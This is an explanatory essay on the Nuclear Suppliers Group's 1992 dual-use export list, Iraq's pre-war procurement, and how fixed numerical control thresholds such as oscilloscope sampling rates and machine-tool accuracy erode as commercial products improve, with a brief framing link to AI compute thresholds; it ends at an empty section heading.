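# How commercial progress overtakes numerical controls: the Nuclear Suppliers Group dual-use list and AI compute thresholds

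## Iraq's hidden programme and the 1992 dual-use list

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is a group of governments that have agreed common rules for exporting goods that could help another country make nuclear weapons. No treaty created it, and Bromley and Brockmann (2025), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, call it an informal group of states. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington think tank, counts 48 participating governments, none of which has a legal duty to follow the group's guidelines. Each government writes the guidelines into its own export regulations, and its own officials grant or refuse each licence.

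The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps two lists. The trigger list covers goods made for nuclear work, such as reactors and the equipment for enriching uranium (raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction). The dual-use list, which dates from 1992, covers industrial goods used in both civilian factories and weapons programmes, such as machine tools, furnaces, special steels and power supplies. Machine tools are too common for the group to control them all, so many entries on the list set a numerical limit, such as an accuracy or an electrical output, and cover only the products beyond it. Commercial products have since reached some of those limits. Some governments now have rules for artificial intelligence that apply above a fixed amount of training computation, and those rules could become outdated in the same way.

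### A list for nuclear goods only

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, a party may supply equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons only if the material comes under safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The treaty did not define the equipment. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Strulak 1993) recounts how a committee of treaty parties drew up a list in 1974 of goods whose export would trigger safeguards. India exploded a nuclear device the same year. In 1975 seven supplier governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to tighten the rules. The group had grown to fifteen by September 1977. It adopted guidelines with a slightly longer trigger list,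 and the IAEA published them in February 1978 as information circular INFCIRC/254.

The group then did not meet for more than thirteen years. Strulak, a Polish ambassador who attended the London talks and chaired the 1992 Warsaw meeting, blames this mainly on commercial interest, since some suppliers did not want stricter conditions than those of 1977. Governments kept applying the guidelines at home, but nobody updated the list, which had never covered ordinary lathes or furnaces.

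A government that cannot import centrifuges (machines that spin uranium gas very fast to separate its isotopes) can import tools and steel and try to make its own. The NSG's account, *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?*, describes an NPT member that bought dual-use goods that the guidelines didn't cover and used them to build trigger-list items. The account doesn't name the country, but it was Iraq.

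### What the inspectors found

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its nuclear holdings and admit inspectors. The IAEA had no hard information about secret nuclear work, only years of press speculation, according to an IAEA article on the first inspections. The agency's eighth inspection report, which the UN circulated as *Note by the Secretary-General* (1991), gives a chronology of what followed. On 18 April Iraq denied having any nuclear material usable in weapons. Inspectors arrived in May. By early July the IAEA team had concluded that Iraq had an undeclared programme to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, and on 7 July Iraq disclosed work on three enrichment methods: electromagnetic, chemical and centrifuge. In October it admitted research on nuclear weapons. The IAEA later found no indication that Iraq had succeeded in producing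 one, according to conclusions reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

By November 1991 the inspectors had identified the makers of most of the equipment that Iraq had used, or meant to use, to build and run centrifuges. Much of it was equipment that civilian industry also buys, including a flow-forming machine (which presses metal into thin tubes), an electron-beam welder, three large computer-controlled machine tools, a furnace, balancing machines, valves, and converters that supply motors with high-frequency current. Several pieces came with fittings for centrifuge parts, and the inspectors held that suppliers must have known the purpose or could have worked it out. They were less critical of the foundries that cast iron for the electromagnets, because a rough casting gave no clue to its use. It is hard to see how a control list could have described those castings well enough to cover them,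 as it can a flow-forming machine.

Those machines are the strongest evidence that the nuclear programme used ordinary industrial goods. The IAEA's *Photo Gallery 3, Inspection Findings 1991-1998* also shows a computer-controlled machine tool that Iraq had used to make centrifuge components. However, several of the best-documented purchases went to other arms programmes.

H&H Metalform, a German firm of seven people, won an Iraqi contract worth 27.4 million Deutschmarks in 1987. Albright (2001) writes in *Preventing Illegal Exports* that the contract was for flow-forming machines to make steel tubes for ballistic missiles. The firm later agreed to supply a machine for centrifuge rotors too, and the inspectors' list of centrifuge equipment includes an H&H flow-forming machine. The firm thus sold the same type of machine to both the missile and centrifuge programmes, and a licensing officer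 probably had little besides the tooling to tell the machines apart.

The British case is better known. Matrix Churchill was a Coventry machine-tool maker that an Iraqi-controlled company had bought in 1987. In October 1988 it applied for a licence for a £10 million contract, stating a civilian purpose, and officials approved it. The equipment was for making long-range artillery rockets, according to *Matrix Churchill Group*, from Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks. The licence lapsed in February 1990 before the firm had delivered anything. Officials renewed it in July, and the shipment stopped only because Iraq invaded Kuwait the next month. HM Customs & Excise, in *The Prosecution of Henderson, Abraham and Allen (Matrix Churchill)* (1996), also gives a stated civil use as the basis for the licence. Its prosecution of three of the firm's executives collapsed in November 1992, when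 a former minister's evidence in court contradicted his written statement.

By the end of that year inspectors had found 150 Matrix Churchill machine tools in Iraq and tied 50 of them to the missile programme. Few, if any, had belonged to the centrifuge programme before the war. But when inspectors graded fifteen of the machines, they rated thirteen as "key" or "useful" for making centrifuge components. Matrix Churchill had also made centrifuge parts to Iraqi drawings in its own workshops in 1989 and 1990.

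The US Commerce Department approved 771 export licences for Iraq between 1985 and August 1990. *Licensing Mass Destruction*, a report by the Wisconsin Project, which argues for tighter controls, puts their value at more than $1.5 billion. Two of the licences, from January and February 1988, covered machine tools and lasers worth $1.4 million. The buyer was a procurement agent for Iraq's Scud missiles, and the stated purpose was military repair work, including rocket cases. Another licence allowed the sale of a $2.8 million computer to the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, which was at the centre of the nuclear programme. It is less certain what the commission did with its American computers. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1994), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, counts 23 licences from fiscal years 1988 and 1989 for computer equipment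 to buyers that the United Nations later linked to the nuclear weapons programme. It cites a government assessment that Iraq "may have" used such computers to design weapons and run machine tools.

At least one sale failed by luck. In 1989 the manufacturer Consarc told the Commerce Department that it meant to sell Iraq a high-performance furnace that could aid a nuclear programme. On 1 July 1990 Cocom, the committee through which Western allies controlled exports to the Soviet bloc, dropped its controls on thirty categories of equipment, including furnaces of this kind. The White House had to intervene after the goods had been crated, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Weak U.S. Export Controls Contribute to Iraqi WMD Efforts*.

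### From The Hague to Warsaw

The NSG governments began work on the dual-use list two months before the first inspection, although short accounts present it as a response to what the inspectors discovered. They set up a working group to draft the list when they met again in The Hague on 5–7 March 1991. According to a summary of the British record, NonPro Archive's *Pages 10-12 from FCO 177-95* (2023), they already acknowledged that exports of nuclear-sensitive goods were a problem and that no agreed multilateral controls existed. Strulak dates the change of mind to late 1990 and says the war made it urgent. The inspections then gave the negotiators new evidence as they drafted the list, but Iraq began to release more about its procurement networks only after talks in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

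After a year of negotiation, 27 governments adopted the arrangement at a meeting in Warsaw from 31 March to 3 April 1992. In its closing statement, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) announced guidelines and a list of some 65 items, and said that a "significant gap" in export controls had been closed. The governments also agreed to make significant new nuclear exports to a state without nuclear weapons only if all of that state's nuclear activities were under IAEA safeguards.

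The governments notified the IAEA in diplomatic notes of 15 May, and in July the agency published the text as *Communications Received from Certain Member States* (1992), numbered INFCIRC/254/Rev.1/Part 2. The trigger-list guidelines became Part 1. The IAEA only published the rules, and the governments remained responsible for enforcing them. A British minister told Parliament that July that the governments meant to apply the new rules by the end of the year (Hansard, 1992), and Strulak gives 1 January 1993 as the date they took effect. National regulations did not all change at once, and in March 1994 the US Commerce Department published a rule bringing the American list closer to the NSG's.

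### What the list covers and how a licence works

The 1992 annex has eight categories.

| Category | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial equipment | 8 | Machine tools, measuring machines, vacuum furnaces, robots |
| Materials | 16 | High-strength aluminium, maraging steel, beryllium |
| Uranium isotope separation equipment | 14 | Frequency changers, lasers, vacuum pumps |
| Heavy water plant equipment | 5 | Distillation columns, specialised pumps |
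| Implosion systems development equipment | 5 | Flash X-ray machines, high-speed cameras |
| Explosives and related equipment | 4 | Detonators, capacitors |
| Nuclear testing equipment | 3 | Oscilloscopes, photomultiplier tubes |
| Other | 7 | Neutron generators, remote manipulators, tritium |

That makes 62 numbered entries, or 65 counting sub-entries separately. An entry covers every variety of the item unless it includes a technical specification, in which case it covers only products that meet the specification, whether new or second-hand. The controls also cover technology directly associated with a listed item, meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use it, but not basic research or information already in the public domain.

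A manufacturer that wants to sell a listed machine tool to a car-parts factory abroad applies to its own government for an export licence. The basic principle is that officials should refuse if the machine is for nuclear explosives, or for nuclear plants outside IAEA safeguards, in a state without nuclear weapons. They should also refuse if the risk of diversion to such work is unacceptable. They consider whether the buyer's country belongs to the NPT or a similar treaty and accepts safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, whether the machine suits the stated purpose, and whether that purpose makes sense for the buyer. A history of clandestine purchasing or an earlier refusal counts against the sale.

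Before approving the export, the officials should obtain a statement from the end user, here the factory, of what it will do with the machine and where. They should also obtain an explicit assurance that neither the machine nor any copy of it will be used for nuclear explosives or unsafeguarded nuclear work. If the buyer's country does not follow the NSG guidelines, they also need an assurance that nobody will pass the machine on to a third country without the exporting government's consent.

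Listed items can still be sold, but a government reviews the sale first, and its officials judge whether it should go ahead. Governments also keep the right to apply the guidelines to goods that are not on the list.

### How licensing worked in practice

The best numbers on such judgements come from the GAO's 1994 report. They cover licensing under an older American list, the Nuclear Referral List, in fiscal years 1985 to 1992. The NSG governments were about to adopt this kind of licensing more widely, but the numbers don't measure the results of the NSG list itself.

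In those eight years the Commerce Department approved 336,389 licences for nuclear-related dual-use goods, worth about $264 billion. Of these, 54,862 (16 per cent) were for 36 countries that the government regarded as a potential proliferation concern. The department approved 87 per cent of applications for those countries, denied 1.2 per cent and returned the rest without a decision. The worldwide approval rate was slightly higher, at 89.1 per cent.

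The auditors then looked closely at eight countries: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. From fiscal year 1988 to 1992, officials approved 24,048 of 27,567 applications to export to them and denied 289. The auditors thought most of these decisions were sound. But 1,508 of the approvals, worth $350 million, were for exports to organisations known or suspected to be involved in developing nuclear explosives or making the material for them. Of those, 880 were for Israeli organisations.

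The GAO had no evidence that any of the 1,508 licences had helped a weapons programme, but this is weak reassurance because officials seldom checked. In fiscal years 1991 and 1992 they checked the buyer before licensing in 221 of the 8,370 cases that Commerce referred to the Energy Department, or 2.6 per cent, and made 56 checks on goods after shipment. In the eight countries, about 63 per cent of the checks before licensing concerned items that weapons-laboratory officials considered of lesser concern. Nor did the US government systematically verify other governments' assurances, although the new NSG rules would also rely on assurances. In late 1989 it approved two grinding machines, worth $1.5 million and capable of making critical nuclear weapon components, for a military buyer in Pakistan. The approval required the exporter to report on the machines periodically, but the government never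 received a report.

Some licence applications also never reached the agencies that were supposed to review them. The Commerce Department approved about 130 licences for listed goods to countries of concern without the Energy Department's review, which Commerce's own regulations required. Of the applications Energy received for the most sensitive buyers, it sent only 26 per cent to the interagency group where the Defense Department and the arms control agency had a vote. Energy had discretion over which applications to send, and its officials said that the remaining exports would not help a nuclear programme. The GAO complained that the other agencies could not see those cases and so could not disagree.

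Computers made up 86 per cent of the licences for the 36 countries, because banks, hospitals and factories all wanted them. Licences for goods with few civilian uses were rare. Worldwide, the department approved one licence for maraging steel and eight for spin-forming and flow-forming machines in eight years. Few firms had a legitimate need for these goods, and Energy officials believed that illegitimate buyers did not apply because they expected a refusal.

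To deal with the large number of computer cases, the government eased computer licensing in 1987 and again in 1990. Between fiscal years 1987 and 1992, the number of licences for listed goods fell by 81 per cent worldwide, and computers accounted for most of the drop. In October 1993 the government limited the nuclear licensing requirement for computers to supercomputers going to countries of concern. The NSG's 1992 list has no entry for computers, so the GAO's totals are a poor guide to how much work that list created for licensing offices.

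## What a control parameter does and two ways it can fail over time

A control parameter is a measurable property, such as accuracy or frequency, that governments use to decide whether an export rule covers a product. The threshold is the value at which control begins. The 1992 dual-use list, for example, covers electrolytic cells that can make more than 250 grams of fluorine an hour. The parameter is production capacity, and the threshold is 250 grams an hour. Fluorine is used to make uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. An exporter can usually check whether a product exceeds the threshold by reading its data sheet, without knowing anything about the customer.

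The threshold determines only whether officials review a sale. If it is set in the wrong place, they spend their time on harmless sales or never see the dangerous ones.

### The forms a threshold takes

The simplest entries on the list that the IAEA published in 1992 set a single minimum. Examples are the fluorine cells and the gas gun, a laboratory device for studying materials under shock, which the list covers if it can fire a projectile at 2 kilometres a second or more. A product that meets the minimum stays under control however much it improves. Where a smaller number is better, as with the positioning error of machine tools, the limit is a maximum. For machines that measure the dimensions of parts, the maximum depends on the length measured. The list covers a machine if its uncertainty is (1.25 + L/1000) micrometres or less, where L is the measured length in millimetres. For a length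 of half a metre, that is 1.75 micrometres.

Other entries control a band with a lower and an upper limit. The list covers hollow tungsten cylinders heavier than 20 kilograms with an inside diameter of more than 100 but less than 300 millimetres, and certain heat-resistant crucibles with volumes between 150 millilitres and 8 litres. A crucible can therefore fall outside the control by being either too large or too small.

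Many entries set several conditions, and a product needs a licence under that entry only if it meets all of them. A superconducting magnet is on the list only if its field exceeds 2 teslas, its length is more than twice its inner diameter, that diameter exceeds 300 millimetres, and the field is uniform to better than 1 per cent over the central half of the inner volume. The entry for portable pulse generators of the kind that can fire detonators has seven conditions, including a dust-tight enclosure and a weight below 25 kilograms.

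As ordinary products improve, they can far exceed one limit in such an entry without coming under control, provided that they stay short of another. The entry for pulsed carbon dioxide lasers covers only those with an average power above 500 watts, more than 250 pulses a second, and pulses shorter than 200 nanoseconds. Industrial lasers for cutting and welding already delivered 1 to 5 kilowatts in 1992, up to ten times the power limit. They stayed off the list because they ran continuously or in longer pulses, and the drafters added a note to make this clear. Further increases in power alone would not have brought them under control.

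Some entries have no performance number. The list names chlorine trifluoride, a reactive chemical, without qualification. It describes packings for heavy-water distillation towers by their material, their chemical treatment and the purpose they were designed for. It also covers platinised catalysts "specially designed or prepared" for certain reactions with heavy water or tritium. Commercial progress can't make these entries outdated by pushing products past a numerical limit, because they don't set one. But where an entry depends on purpose, somebody has to decide what the designer intended, which is harder to check than a number. The drafters also used purpose to narrow some numerical entries, to exclude magnets for medical scanners and furnaces for semiconductor wafers.

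### Where to put the number

How well a threshold works depends on the performance that nuclear weapons work needs and the performance that ordinary industry buys. If weapons work needs much better equipment than factories normally use, a threshold set between those levels will separate the two uses fairly well, but no threshold will do so if factories buy equipment as good as weapons work needs.

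The clearest treatment of this concerns computers, which the United States and its allies controlled separately from the NSG list. In *Building on the Basics*, a study for the US government, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) tried to derive a threshold from evidence. They first estimated a lower bound, the performance below which governments could not realistically stop computers from spreading. It depended on how many machines the makers sold, how small the machines were, how many firms and dealers handled them, and what other countries could build for themselves. They then estimated an upper bound from the least demanding military uses that needed performance above the lower bound. A sensible threshold lies between the two. They argued that if no such range exists, the whole control is in doubt, not just the threshold.

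They measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. One group of military research applications began at roughly 7,000, and a group of operational uses, such as battlefield surveillance, began at 10,000, so there was a narrow gap between the lower bound and these uses. The actual American threshold for a supercomputer was 1,500, well below the lower bound, so it covered machines whose spread they thought nobody could prevent. They expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

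For nuclear weapons, the gap may never have existed. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), written for the US Congress, concluded that high-performance computers had never been essential for designing even fairly sophisticated nuclear weapons. The United States had designed highly advanced weapons on far weaker computers, and the Soviet Union and China had managed with even weaker ones. Fast computers helped more with thermonuclear weapons, especially where a country had test data to check the calculations against. A threshold high enough to spare ordinary business could therefore delay some advanced work, but it could hardly stop a first bomb. This mismatch was there from the start and was not caused by later progress in computing.

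### Over-capture and under-capture

A threshold can fail through over-capture, which means controlling ordinary products that the rule was not meant to single out, or through under-capture, which means failing to control products or activities that pose the danger the rule was written for. It can do both at once if some harmless products exceed it while some dangerous work can be done below it.

Over-capture can be large. In September 1993 the US government announced that it would raise the level at which computers needed a licence for most destinations from 12.5 to 194 Mtops. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the Commerce Department estimated that this would free about $30 billion of exports a year, roughly half of the computer exports that then needed some form of licence. The figure is a rough guide to the size of the problem, because it counts exports that needed permission,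 most of which would have gone ahead anyway.

Better measurements are hard to get. The department's database could total licences by control number, but not the value of each type of product they covered. Applicants often based the values on two-year sales forecasts, and officials didn't know which sales took place. A customer who bought elsewhere to avoid the paperwork left no record. Under-capture is even harder to measure, because products below the threshold usually generate no applications to count.

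Smuggling and misclassification are separate problems that can look like a bad threshold. A trader who ships a listed machine without a licence is breaking a rule that covers the right machine. Misclassification happens when an exporter or official misreads the specification or files the machine under the wrong entry. Governments deal with both through inspections, penalties and training, and neither is a reason to change the number.

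Foreign availability is the supply of comparable goods from countries or firms outside a control. Even a threshold that sorts products perfectly may achieve little if a buyer who is refused a licence can order the same machine elsewhere. American officials worried about this for nuclear goods well before the NSG list, and the GAO's *Controlling Exports of Dual-Use Nuclear-Related Equipment* (1983) examined it. By 1994 the Office of Technology Assessment found that very few technologies useful to weapons programmes were made only in the United States. Governments can address the problem directly by bringing more suppliers into the control, but they may raise the threshold instead, which makes the two problems hard to tell apart. Goodman and colleagues accounted for both problems in their lower bound, which reflected mass-market sales as well as computers that Russia, China and India built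 themselves.

### The argument that thresholds erode

Erosion is the growth over time of over-capture, under-capture or both, because technology moved while the threshold did not. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) held that advances in computing had already made fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete, and suggested indexing them to performance. The Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* makes a similar complaint about recent limits on advanced technology exports to China. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

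1. A threshold stays fixed until governments revise it.
2. Meanwhile, ordinary commercial products improve in the property that it measures.
3. Governments revise more slowly than the products improve.
4. So the threshold separates dangerous goods from ordinary ones less and less well.

Export controls on computers give the best reason to doubt that thresholds are fixed, because governments have repeatedly changed them. The United States and Japan agreed on a threshold of 195 Mtops in 1991, and the American figure rose to 1,500 in February 1994. The GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) charts further changes up to 2002. But a changed threshold doesn't necessarily separate the right goods. An earlier GAO report, also titled *Export Controls*, found that the government had raised the limits because it believed the machines had become too widely available to control. Officials had not clearly stated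 which security interests the various performance levels protected. They were following the market, which reduces over-capture but could let through machines that still matter for security.

Products improve only where customers will pay for the improvement. Computer buyers nearly always want more speed. It is much harder to think of a mass market for gas guns that exceed 2 kilometres a second, or a growing one for tungsten cylinders of the listed size. Industrial buyers of carbon dioxide lasers wanted more power, but they did not need very short pulses to cut steel. Each entry therefore has to be checked separately to see whether buyers will pay for more of the property it measures. If an entry has several conditions, ordinary products will meet it only if buyers will pay for improvement in every property that still falls short.

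The harm from slow revision depends on how quickly the product changes. Goodman and colleagues estimated that a new computer took no more than two years to reach a mature market, and they urged a review at least every twelve months. By their account, the government tended to put off reviews until industry applied considerable pressure. A slow committee may be fast enough for a steel alloy or a furnace that changes little in a decade. Governments can also ease the licensing procedure without changing the threshold, as the United States did for computers in 1987 and 1990.

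The argument also has a gap, because its three premises, even if they all hold, lead only to over-capture. A fixed threshold still covers every product it covered before, plus the ordinary ones that have since reached it. Under-capture must have another cause. Better methods might let a weapons programme do the same work with weaker equipment. A buyer might combine several products that each fall below the threshold, and Goodman and colleagues warned that networks of smaller computers did not fit a measure designed for single machines. Governments might also raise the threshold to relieve industry and set it above the level needed for weapons work.

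A threshold is also no longer the only legal barrier. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), governments should require authorisation even for an unlisted product if it is, or may be, intended for use in connection with a nuclear explosive activity. This rule, known as a catch-all control, limits the harm from a threshold set too high, provided that the exporter or a government learns the purpose in time. That is a significant condition, since Iraq's buyers gave civilian purposes for equipment that went to arms factories.

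### How long a threshold lasts

A simple model shows which quantities matter most. Suppose that the best ordinary product falls short of the threshold by a factor r, so that r = 4 means it has a quarter of the controlled performance. Suppose that it improves by a fraction g each year. After t years its performance has grown by a factor of (1 + g)^t, and it reaches the threshold when that factor equals r. Taking logarithms gives the crossing time:

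t = ln(r) / ln(1 + g)

When a smaller number is better, r is the product's error divided by the permitted error, and the product's error shrinks by a factor of 1 + g each year.

The revision lag is the time between a technical change that makes a threshold unsuitable and the date a new rule applies in national law. In the model, it starts when the best ordinary product crosses the threshold. Suppose that products range from that one down to one with a tenth of its performance, are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and all improve at the same annual rate, g. After a lag of L years, the share of the range under control is L × ln(1 + g) / ln(10), until the whole range is controlled.

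All the figures in this table are invented. The best product starts a factor of four short of the threshold.

| Yearly improvement | Years until the best product crosses | Extra years from doubling the threshold | Share of range controlled after a 3-year lag | Share after a 5-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.4 | 14.2 | 6% | 11% |
| 20% | 7.6 | 3.8 | 24% | 40% |
| 40% | 4.1 | 2.1 | 44% | 73% |

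The rate of improvement matters far more than a cautious starting point. Doubling the threshold adds fourteen years before a slow product reaches it, but only about two for a fast one. The same three-year lag is a minor problem in the first row of the table, but puts nearly half the range under control in the last. The threshold also needs repeated revision. At 20 per cent a year, a new threshold set at twice the best current performance lasts 3.8 years. If each revision then takes another three years, some ordinary products are under control about 44 per cent of the time.

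The model leaves out that real products improve in jumps and that the share of product models over the threshold can differ from the share of sales. Cheap product models usually sell in the largest numbers and cross the threshold last, so the burden on trade may stay small for some years and then grow quickly. The model also has no term for the performance that nuclear work needs. That performance level limits how far the threshold can usefully be raised, because once ordinary products reach it, raising the threshold further only exchanges over-capture for under-capture.

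The 1995 computer forecasts show how soon the lower bound can reach such a ceiling. They imply that it was rising by about a third each year. From 4,500 Mtops in mid-1995, it would reach the 7,000 needed for the first group of military applications in about a year and a half, and the 10,000 needed for the second in just under three years. If growth before 1995 was similar, the lower bound had passed 1,500 Mtops in about 1991, so a threshold of 1,500 was already too low when the United States adopted it more than two years later.

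### The oscilloscope entry

An oscilloscope graphs an electrical signal's voltage over time. Weapons scientists used oscilloscopes to record very brief signals from tests, and the NSG listed them in 1992 as nuclear testing equipment. For analogue instruments, the main control parameter was bandwidth, roughly the highest frequency an instrument can follow without losing much of the signal. The threshold was usually 1 gigahertz, or a billion cycles a second, but 4 gigahertz for some types.

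The list set different conditions for digital oscilloscopes, which measure voltage at intervals and store the results. It covered those that could record a one-off event by sampling it more than one billion times a second, with a resolution of at least 8 bits (256 voltage levels) and storage for at least 256 samples. The storage requirement can't have excluded many fast digital instruments even in 1992, because 256 samples at 8 bits each fill only a quarter of a kilobyte and span about a quarter of a microsecond at the threshold rate. The sampling rate therefore probably determined whether most of these instruments were covered.

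Entry-level oscilloscopes for hobbyists and classrooms, which cost a few hundred dollars, now commonly take one to two billion samples a second, with 8-bit or 12-bit resolution and memory for millions of samples. Under the 1992 wording, a model rated at exactly one billion would fall just outside the control, and a slightly faster one would need a licence. Yet many of these instruments have a bandwidth of only 50 to 100 megahertz, a tenth or less of the limit for analogue models, so their input circuits blur fast signals before sampling them. Because the entry set no bandwidth condition for digital models, it would now cover cheap instruments that are poor at recording the signals that concerned the drafters.

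Without waiting for that to happen, the NSG agreed in May 1997 to remove oscilloscopes from the list, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Liberalization of Export Controls for Oscilloscopes* (1997). The bureau, then the Commerce Department's export licensing office, put the American change into effect on 6 August, and the European list changed the same day. Oscilloscopes are absent from the list of March 2000, reprinted in the South African Department of Trade and Industry's *Declaration of Certain Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials and Related Technology Items* (2002), and from the list of July 2023. The entry number 5.B.4, unused since 2013, is not left over from the oscilloscope entry, because in 2000 it belonged to electronic streak and framing cameras, which photograph very fast events.

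The removal was mainly for commercial reasons. The Bureau of Export Administration's announcement cited a large rise in world demand since the arrival of mass-produced, relatively inexpensive digital models, which were used to test and repair telecommunications equipment, computers and consumer electronics. The bureau valued the world market at only $50 million to $100 million a year, but expected the change to cut its licence applications by more than 11 per cent. This is strong evidence of over-capture. Foreign availability was not the problem, because only the United States, Britain and Switzerland produced the relevant instruments, and American firms held over 70 per cent of the market.

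It is less clear how much of this was erosion. The rise of cheap digital models fits the argument well. But *Nuclear Non-Proliferation*, a chapter of the US government's report to Congress on export controls, mentions three years of consultations before the agreement, so governments were discussing the entry by about 1994, only two years after adopting it. The GAO had also found oscilloscopes among the common equipment that the United States licensed in large numbers for countries of concern between 1985 and 1992. The older American list may have used different limits, but the NSG entry probably overlapped with ordinary trade from the start, and the overlap then grew.

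The military use of oscilloscopes also remained. The Bureau of Export Administration said the government was still concerned about their value in nuclear weapons testing. This may be why the NSG governments, when they dropped the entry, also approved an American statement committing them to prevent misuse of the instruments. The three producing countries agreed to keep national controls. The United States kept the 1992 numbers in its own regulations, but now required a licence only for countries of nuclear concern and those it had designated as supporters of terrorism. In effect, it now used the destination as well as the sampling rate to identify a risky sale.

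The national controls did not last either. In November 2016 the United States dropped its nuclear licence requirement for oscilloscopes, leaving them under anti-terrorism controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Removal of Certain Nuclear Nonproliferation NP Column 2 Controls* (2016) gives consistency with other suppliers as the reason. By then no other NSG government, including Britain's and Switzerland's, required a licence for these instruments on nuclear grounds.

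## Machine tools and the six-micrometre threshold

Oscilloscopes left the dual-use list after five years, but machine tools have been on it since 1992. So has the entry's best-known number, a positioning accuracy of 6 micrometres for lathes and milling machines, which is roughly a tenth of the width of a human hair. The entry is a useful but imperfect test of the erosion argument. Factories pay for accuracy, but the rules around the number have changed, governments measure accuracy in different ways, and the longest dispute has been about another control parameter, the number of axes.

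### How the machines work

A machine tool cuts metal or another hard material to shape. A lathe spins the part against a tool (turning), a milling machine moves a spinning cutter across the part, and a grinding machine wears material away with an abrasive wheel. Under numerical control, a computer program moves the tool and the part, which machinists once did by turning handwheels.

An axis is an independent movement that the computer controls. Linear axes slide the tool or the part along a straight line, and rotary axes turn or tilt it. With contouring control, the computer varies the speeds of two or more axes together so that the tool follows a curve. A five-axis machine usually has three linear and two rotary axes and can move them all at once. It can cut a turbine blade in one go, while a simpler machine would have to stop for the operator to reposition the part.

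Positioning accuracy is how closely an axis reaches its commanded position, and a smaller figure is better. The Nuclear Suppliers Group specifies how to test it. The machine and the measuring equipment first spend twelve hours at the same temperature, with the slides cycling as they will in the test. The axis then travels at its top speed from one end to the other, stopping at target positions along the way, while the other axes stay at mid-travel. The machine keeps any mechanical, electronic or software correction that the maker will export with it. This definition has hardly changed since 1992. It tests one axis at a time, so it shows little about how accurately a five-axis machine cuts when all its axes are moving.

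### The entries of 1992 and 2023

A machine needs a licence if it meets any one of the criteria for its type. The magnet and laser entries, by contrast, cover only products that meet every condition.

| Feature | 1992 | July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Turning | Better than 6 µm on any linear axis, with an exclusion at 5 µm | Better than 6 µm on any linear axis, if the machine takes diameters above 35 mm |
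| Milling | Same as turning | Better than 6 µm on any linear axis |
| Grinding | Better than 4 µm on any linear axis | Better than 4 µm on any linear axis |
| Two or more contouring rotary axes | Turning, milling and grinding | Milling and grinding |
| Five or more contouring axes | No separate criterion | Milling and grinding |
| Tilting spindle | Milling and grinding | No criterion |
| Wobble of the spindle | Less than 0.6 µm in one turn | No criterion |
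| Accuracy of a rotary axis | Better than 0.001° | No criterion |
| Machines that cut with electric sparks | Wire type with five or more axes; other types with two or more rotary axes | Non-wire type with two or more rotary axes |
| Water-jet, electron-beam and laser cutters | Two or more rotary axes accurate to better than 0.003° | Not in the entry |
| Long milling machines | No exclusion | Excluded if the x-axis is longer than 2 m and worse than 30 µm |
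| Test standard | Draft of ISO 230/2 | ISO 230/2, 1988 edition |

The thresholds of 6 and 4 micrometres are the same in both years, but the exclusion at 5 micrometres makes a large difference. A note under the 6-micrometre rule in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1992) exempts lathes and milling machines with an accuracy "along one linear axis" of 5 micrometres or worse. A lathe accurate to 3 micrometres on one axis and 5.5 on another meets the main rule because of the first axis, but is exempt because of the second. Read literally, the accuracy rule covered only machines that were better than 5 micrometres on every linear axis, and the 6-micrometre threshold had no effect. Reading "one" as "exactly one" doesn't solve the problem, since that would exempt a machine with one poor axis and control a worse machine with two.

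The 2023 text has no such note. The same lathe now needs a licence if it can machine diameters above 35 millimetres. The accuracy rule for lathes and milling machines is therefore tighter than in 1992, although the accuracy figure is the same. Most of the other changes relax the controls. The 2023 text drops the criteria for spindle wobble and rotary accuracy, as well as the separate controls on precision spindles, position sensors, slideways and diamond cutting inserts. It also exempts machines that can make only gears, crankshafts, camshafts, cutting tools or extruder worms.

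The main addition, the five-axis criterion, dates from the group's 2005 plenary meeting. The IAEA's *INFCIRC/254/Rev.7/Part 2* (2006) contains the amended entries for milling and grinding. Most five-axis machines already met the criterion of two rotary axes, but the new wording also covers hexapods, which move the tool on a set of struts and can control five axes without a rotary axis.

If its government agrees, a maker can measure five machines of a model and use the average for each axis instead of testing every machine it sells. When a lathe or milling machine falls outside the control but is accurate to 8 micrometres or better, the maker should confirm the figure every eighteen months. The same applies to grinding machines accurate to 6 micrometres or better. These repeat checks give officials some protection against a model that starts just outside the threshold and improves without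 anybody reporting it.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has updated its list twice since the July 2023 text. The EU's *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) draws on a list of July 2024, and the group announced another update in July 2025. Neither update seems to have changed the controls on machine tools. The 2025 change that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) describes concerns turboexpanders, which are used in heavy-water plants. The UK Export Control Joint Unit's *Upcoming updates to the UK strategic export control list* (2025) lists six codes that the unit was changing to match the group's decisions, and none is for machine tools. In April 2026 the IAEA published the decisions of 2023 to 2025 together as INFCIRC/254/Rev.13/Part 2.

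### One machine under three tests

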